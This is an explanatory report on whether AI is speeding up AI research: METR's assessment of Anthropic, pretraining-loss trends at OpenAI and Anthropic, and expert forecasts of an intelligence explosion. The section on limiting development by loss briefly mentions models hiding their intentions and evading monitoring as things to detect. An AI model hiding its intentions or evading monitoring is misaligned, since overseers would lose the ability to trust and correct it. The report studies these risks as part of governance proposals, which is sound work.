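METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This matters because a company that started buying chips faster would also have improved its models faster, even without a feedback loop. The finding does not entirely rule out a jump from one unusually large model, since a company can divide its training compute unevenly among models while the total follows its long-term trend.

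Another worry is that Anthropic might have trained its models more closely towards the kinds of tasks in the index. Internal benchmarks keep published answers out of the training data, but a developer can still train its models on the same skills. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate their scores and make 1.4 too low. The published data do not show which is right. Pretraining loss offers a separate check because it does not depend on a choice of benchmarks.

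*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments by a pseudonymous writer, suggests a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have sped up by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step, as OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's pace of progress on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced such models. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Epoch AI also found in April that reasoning models had driven the acceleration on its measures.

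This would help explain why the acceleration shrinks when the comparison includes other developers, because OpenAI's earlier gains make the old trend steeper. METR partly agrees, as it thinks causes other than AI's help played a large role in late 2025. If the cause was a method that arrived late, the trend should steepen once and then stay straight or flatten, but if AI is speeding up research and keeps getting better at it, the trend should keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects that it already has, with progress about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently, but the scores are too uncertain to show this.

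Hiring could also have contributed. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one said it was probably the biggest factor. But staff numbers were also growing before October 2025, so hiring explains the acceleration only if the company started hiring faster or the new staff were unusually good.

### How much AI contributed

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and everything else alone to about 1.2 times. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

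Some interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher told METR that staff used to leave some ideas untested because each took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more. If a researcher can set up five experiments in the time one used to take, and has the chips to run them, the team will find more improvements even if AI contributes no good ideas. Staff also described early signs of AI working more independently on some parts of model training.

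Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that to double overall progress, AI must have sped up the researchers by far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has five steps:

1. AI caused roughly the whole doubling.
2. Capabilities depend on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to supply one unit of growth a year, two in total. Doubling the total to four, with training compute still supplying one, requires three from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. If they had supplied two thirds of the growth before, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
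3. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore need 4 to 9 times as much labour.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.
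5. After several months of this, the uplift needed may be about tenfold.

A tenfold labour uplift would be like giving each researcher ten days to think, write and talk for every calendar day. This is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

The result depends heavily on the first step. The table shows the results of the second and third steps for different AI-driven speed-ups in progress, assuming that training compute and algorithms previously contributed equally to progress.

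| Progress speed-up from AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's range of plausible speed-ups, from 1.3 to 3, thus covers a tenfold range of labour uplifts, even before the adjustment for harder ideas.

The third step matters just as much. Kwa uses a rule of Greenblatt's that gives labour slightly more weight than compute and leaves out Cotra's other steps. By that rule, an uplift of 3.5 would double the pace of research. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what its staff reported. If labour and experiments are strong complements, no uplift would be enough. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers could only double total research effort without more chips, and the second step requires 2.5 to 3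 times. So if METR is right about both the pace and the cause, chips constrain research less than the more pessimistic estimates of σ imply.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now say the best internal model makes them about 12 times faster, close to the calculated tenfold. The match is weak support for the calculation because the 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, an office messaging service, in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, had questioned the earlier fourfold figure, asking exactly what staff were asked and how long they spent answering. METR (2026) had also concluded in May that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed it. The calculation can also give anything from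 about 3 to 40 depending on the assumptions, so many survey results would have seemed to fit.

The growth in these estimates is more informative than their size. Staff put the uplift at about 2 in February, 4 in April and 12 in October. If they exaggerated by the same factor each time, the uplift still rose sixfold in eight months. But people may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, and the polls used different questions.

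### What outsiders cannot check

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose when a redaction affected a conclusion, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

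Readers can partly check the AECI trend, as dprkay's alternative fits show, but they can't check the internal benchmark scores that went into it. The reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are largely missing, so outsiders can't tell whether 80 per cent is a better guess than 40. One Anthropic researcher favoured a factor other than AI as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted what it was. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers largely have to take the choice between them on trust.

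Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is relevant to whether the feedback loop will sustain itself, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether METR had evidence about, for example, the supply of compute for experiments, or simply found no signs of trouble.

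Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a redaction can change readers' impressions. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

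Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide a new training method, but a weaker one to hide how fast the company's inputs have grown. Anthropic could publish its training compute, experiment compute and research staff for each quarter as multiples of an undisclosed starting value. Outsiders could then test the explanations based on chips and hiring without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

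## Pretraining loss as an early indicator

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, and it does not depend on a choice of benchmarks. Developers measure it before any post-training. They used to keep the figures secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026.

### How to calculate it

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives a probability to every possible next word, but only the probability of "chocolate" counts. The tester does this for each word in turn, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is the loss, also called *log-perplexity*. Here are two models with invented probabilities:

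| Next word | Model A | −ln | Model B | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average (loss) | | 2.07 | | 1.77 |

Model B has the lower loss because it assigned higher probabilities to the actual words. *Perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, is 7.9 for model A and 5.8 for model B. So model A's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between about eight equally likely words.

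In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as building a compressor. Good predictions let a program store text in less space by giving short codes to the tokens the model expects and longer codes to the others. A token with a probability of one half needs one bit, and one with a probability of one quarter needs two. Pachocki argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

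For years, pretraining loss followed a scaling law. Wei's *Intuitions on Language Models* (2024) reproduces a 2020 chart that shows the law as nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage.

The curve is probably smooth because loss averages a huge number of predictions that depend on different pieces of knowledge. If a model suddenly learns something that raises its probability for the right token from 1 to 90 per cent on one token in a thousand, the loss falls by only 0.0045. A model learns many such things at different times, and the small drops blend into a smooth curve. Averaging makes loss easy to forecast, but it also means that an important new ability might barely change it.

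### The break of February 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* had called the company's codebase their best test of this kind, because they know it isn't public.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these values, the three models typically give the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. These small differences compound over a long text. For a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4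 does.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the company's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

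The ratio is this uncertain partly because a straight line fits the earlier period poorly. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that even GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little. Loss started falling again with GPT-5.3.

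Under the scaling law, a steady increase in a developer's compute would not produce a break this sharp. If pretraining compute had been doubling every year, it would have had to start growing roughly 140-fold a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast. So either compute had not been growing steadily or something else changed.

### Why the loss might have fallen faster

AI may have begun to find better training methods, which is the explanation that matters most for self-improvement. OpenAI's researchers were certainly getting much more help from agents by the summer. However, Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He would be unlikely to put it that way if he thought AI had already caused such an avalanche in early 2026.

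OpenAI could test this explanation by publishing the same chart with training compute instead of dates, which Raschka would also like to see. If the new models lie on the old curve, extra compute explains the break. If they lie below it, OpenAI has found better algorithms or data, and it would have to check its records to see whether people or AI found them. The company could then retrain a small model with and without each new method and add up the gains from those AI contributed.

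In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong argues that ordinary causes are enough. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied everything its staff had since learned, and then used the chips it had accumulated for several bigger runs in quick succession. The timing fits, since the largest runs take three or four months and gw puts GPT-6.2 five or six months after Spud. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

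The average over the whole period supports gw's explanation. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by 0.15, or between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. If OpenAI had released that progress evenly, nobody would have seen a break. If gw is right, the backlog will run out and loss should fall more slowly again in 2027, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep it falling at least as fast. A large increase in new chips could also keep it falling fast, so anyone checking the prediction would need the figures for compute. OpenAI could settle much of the question sooner by saying when its staff first tested the methods used in Spud. If most of those tests took place in 2024, coding agents can't have contributed much.

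The break could also come partly from the test. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A small sample makes each model's loss less exact, but all the models were tested on the same code, so the differences between them are more reliable than the individual figures.

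Mowshowitz also raises the possibility that nobody corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models divide text into tokens. Suppose the new method turns 1,000 tokens of code into 950 longer ones. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as before would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That would hide two years of progress at the old pace. It could make the slow period look slower than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

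Newer models may also do better on this test simply because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured freely downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, which suggests that testing on code rather than other text makes little difference. OpenAI's models may differ, and the company could check by measuring them again on ordinary prose.

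### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

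Comparing the two companies' loss curves gives a rough test of the rival explanations. Anthropic also relies heavily on AI for its research, but nobody has suggested that it stopped scaling up pretraining for two years. If AI's help caused the whole break at OpenAI, Anthropic's curve should bend about as sharply. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss does seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. So gw's backlog is a good explanation for why OpenAI's break was so sharp. That still leaves a smaller acceleration at both companies, and AI may have contributed to it.

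### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Developers measure it on the base model, so it cannot change when they later train that model to reason or use tools. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on a general capability index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
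| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

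Pretraining loss still matters. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, though neither model had the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. Developers can therefore raise capability in at least two ways, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss reflects only gains from the first.

If loss began to fall seven times as fast, capability scores should have started to rise faster too. The 2026 data are puzzling because neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index had a break at the corresponding time. In a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Better use of these tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes,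 because writing out a chain of reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect improvements in token use as well as in loss.

Suppose, for example, that better reasoning added 12 points to a company's score in 2025 and lower loss added 3, while in 2026 reasoning added 5 and lower loss added 10. The score would rise by 15 points in both years and show no break, even though the gain from lower loss more than tripled. METR describes its notes as rough and partly speculative, and nobody has tested this hypothesis. METR could test it fairly easily by limiting all the models to the same small number of output tokens and checking whether a break then appears in early 2026.

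### Limiting development by loss

Pachocki published the data to support a proposal. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on developers to slow down together, which raised the question of how to measure their pace. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) describes the proposal as an answer to that question. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. For instance, they might agree not to go below 0.70 until they could reliably detect a model that was hiding its intentions.

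One advantage of a limit on loss is that it covers better algorithms, which a cap on training compute would not slow down. Another is that developers can forecast loss from much smaller training runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so a company could know before starting a run whether the model would cross the limit.

The proposal is also urgent if the recent trend continues. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a developer would reach that range in five or six months at the pace since February, compared with about three years at the old pace.

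Kaplan has two more objections to basing limits on loss. The first is that developers can change the figure by adjusting the training data or the test format. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to halve all of a model's probabilities and assign the other half to meaningless tokens. This would raise its log-perplexity from 0.76 to 1.45, which is worse than GPT-3.5's, and the company could undo the change with one line of code. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the model as well as the reported number.

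The other objection is that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Ivanov estimated how much progress would still be possible under a cap, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. A cap might therefore slow progress by about half, with an uncertainty range of a quarter to two thirds. Ivanov warns that the figures may differ for leading companies. These companies might also improve reinforcement learning faster if a cap left them with little else to work on, so the slowdown would probably be less than half.

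Lorica reports a related warning from Anthropic that companies could use a pause to find better ways to train models. They would then have a backlog of improvements ready when the limit rose, and loss could drop abruptly. If gw is right, OpenAI's data for 2026 show how quickly a company can use up such a backlog. A limit would work better if it rose in small steps.

Kaplan proposes using several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI and other developers. These measures would cover more of what matters than loss alone, but the speed-up of research is much harder to measure than loss, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. Loss would be useful alongside the other measures because it is easy to measure and hard to misread when the test stays the same.

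### Whether loss moves first

For a single model, pretraining loss is the earliest indicator. The developer knows it when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and before most staff can use the finished system, and can forecast it before the main run begins. That could give the company several months of warning, but outsiders would get none without prompt reporting. OpenAI, for example, did not publish the evidence of its February break until November.

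Loss has a much weaker record as a warning that progress in general is speeding up. OpenAI's pace on the ECI roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, as nostalgebraist notes, while its loss stayed almost flat, so anyone relying on loss would have missed the acceleration. In 2026, loss broke sharply from its trend while the general indices did not. The mathematical results followed a large drop in loss, but that is one case, and nobody had predicted that they would appear at a loss of 0.76. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

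In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores directly from the training budget, without using loss, and found that this worked better than the previous approach. Their method assumes a fixed ratio of training data to model size, so it too would be less useful while developers were changing their methods quickly.

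Loss is therefore a leading indicator for the part of capability that comes from pretraining, but it is almost no help in predicting gains from other sources. A sudden fall is a good reason to expect stronger models within months, but a flat curve doesn't rule out rapid progress. If OpenAI's capability scores start to rise faster in 2027 without a new post-training method, that would be the first good evidence that a break in the loss trend can be an early sign of a wider acceleration.

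## What experts expected, and how their forecasts did

AI researchers had strong opinions about an intelligence explosion long before anyone measured a speed-up in AI progress. Some of their forecasts are specific enough to compare with what happened in 2026.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 participants in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

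Seventeen participants expected AI to become very good at programming first, then to work more independently, and eventually to make scientific discoveries. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, though sixteen transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Test results so far match that expectation.

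The main split was between company researchers and academics. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to rapid progress proved wrong, but acknowledged that strong believers are more likely to take jobs at these companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Academics have incentives too, and one participant said that those who raise the subject risk being dismissed as crackpots.

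The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme. The interviewers also described a feedback loop before asking whether participants expected an explosion, which may have made the idea seem more natural. Sorting long conversations into categories adds uncertainty. The paper's abstract says that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research models for internal use, but its main text reports that ten of the 20 who took a clear position did.

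One company researcher expected AI to reach a 40-hour time horizon in spring 2027, after about five more doublings of four months each. Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and at the recent pace they would pass 40 hours in January 2027, earlier than he expected. Another participant said he would take an intelligence explosion more seriously once models got better at evaluating research ideas in fields they had not trained on. The TASTE results show no sign of that improvement yet.

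### Surveys of thousands

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered gave the argument at least about an even chance of being correct. Because the argument starts from AI already doing nearly all research and development, their answers do not forecast that this acceleration will happen by any particular date. The question was also about technology in general, which could speed up much later than AI.

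Small changes in wording can greatly change the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the same survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report even odds that machines will outperform people at every possible task by 2047. The date for even odds of fully automating every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. AI research is an occupation, and a survey about automating it could easily have the same problem.

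The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts. In an early round, it asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute at first reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of the scenario, but later corrected the report. By June 2026, the panel was also forecasting when such a scenario would arrive, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes.

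Selection is less of a worry in the large survey than in the interviews, since most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But a representative sample of AI researchers can still forecast AI poorly. In the next wave, in December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, about 28 years earlier than that forecast (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

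Some of these dates may reflect habit more than analysis. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes a much earlier expert survey, notes that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The 2047 date fits that pattern, at 24 years ahead, but the same survey a year earlier gave 2060, which was 38 years ahead.

Surveys are more reliable when they ask researchers what they want than when they ask for forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how fast they think AI will improve.

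### A direct question about acceleration

For a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people directly about acceleration. Eight had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and the other ten were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in general forecasting competitions.

The AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress would have to be at least three times as fast. The median estimate was 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters.

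METR then asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much, which may be why they still thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely even if AI was excellent at research. Few participants would have changed their forecasts if AI had beaten people on RE-Bench's day-long problems, because many already expected that by 2027.

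The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, the experts' median probability was over 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap.

With only eight experts, one person changing their mind could noticeably move the median, and METR warns that participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecast also cannot be scored yet. METR later found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but this was relative to 2024 and 2025, when AI was already improving faster than before. If the pace in those years was 1.5 times the pace from 2018 to 2024, doubling it would give the threefold pace in the question, but that pace would still have to last for two years.

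### AI 2027

The most detailed forecast that can be scored is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought long delays were possible.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, eight months of the scenario would take about a year. The project raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July. Part of the shortfall came from the scenario's starting point. The project says it overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its trial with open-source developers. It thinks the real uplift reached the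 scenario's starting figure late that year. Revenue, however, was well above the scenario's forecast. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest AI company.

In the scenario, AI makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, about twice as fast by the end of the year, and three times as fast in January 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compare the scenario with METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate that AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario.

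Anthropic's lead over the scenario depends on how overall progress is converted into algorithmic progress. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means that algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast. The scenario passes that level around the turn of the year, so the lead would be only a month or two. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters more. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80 per cent of the gain, algorithms were improving about 1.5 times as fast. That is the scenario's figure for early 2026, so Anthropic would be well over half a year behind the scenario.

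*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but it was probably close to right about research in 2026, although its authors had lost some confidence in between. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, three of them moved their dates later during 2025, and two moved them earlier again in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), reports one of these changes, in which Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons, and he had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.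 That change rested on his judgement of what one new model could do, and by August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough.

That August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. They treated METR's report mainly as evidence that the model was wrong. But METR's measurement was uncertain, and earlier evidence had made such a high result very unlikely, so it is also reasonable to suspect that the measurement was too high.

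### Other forecasters

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is far higher, so he was probably wrong, but the bottom of METR's range puts AI's contribution at about 1.24, which is within his forecast. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he also thought it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time by the start of 2028. That forecast is still open. If a model's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, the recent trend reaches that point in spring 2028, slightly after his cutoff.

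Todd's review covers 18 months of forecasts by many people, including himself. Here are some of those he checked:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
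| Task length that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. They have an interest in exciting investors, but they also see models that nobody else has used, and over this period their better information seems to have affected their forecasts more than that interest did.

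The first three measures in the table come from tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest, so these results do not mean that every forecast about AI is too slow. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. AI research includes tasks with and without checkable answers, so the record on benchmarks is only a partial guide to how fast companies will automate that research.

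### Dates for full automation

Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028 if time horizons keep doubling about every three months. Newer data is consistent with this. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 1,050 hours, or six and a half working months, by June 2028. But AI would still fail half of such projects at that point. Its performance on messier work may lag by about a year and a half, in which case it would not reach the same level there until the end of 2029.

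OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic helped write that paper (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Their companies benefit if investors expect automation soon. But the paper also calls for governments to monitor and possibly constrain those companies, so promotion is unlikely to have been the main motive.

Lifland and colleagues forecast a later stage, the "superhuman AI researcher". At this point, a company would prefer its AI researchers working alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

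| Method | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration |
| Extending staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Reports are accurate and uplift keeps growing exponentially |
| Extending Anthropic's automation data | Late 2027 | AI takes over the remaining work as steadily as before |
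| Uplift added by each ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
| Their full model | February 2027 (median) | AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 |

Todd gets a similar result from Anthropic's automation data, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The November update reports that all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

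The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's assessment or on staff members' opinions of their own productivity. Extending the automation data also assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first. The full model's assumption about research judgement is even more doubtful. In its typical run, AI already had the judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026, but two months later the newest models did no better than chance on TASTE when choosing between safety proposals. TASTE covers only one kind of judgement, and models may be better at choosing experiments that make AI more capable. If they aren't, the February date is much too early. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, its dates moved later.

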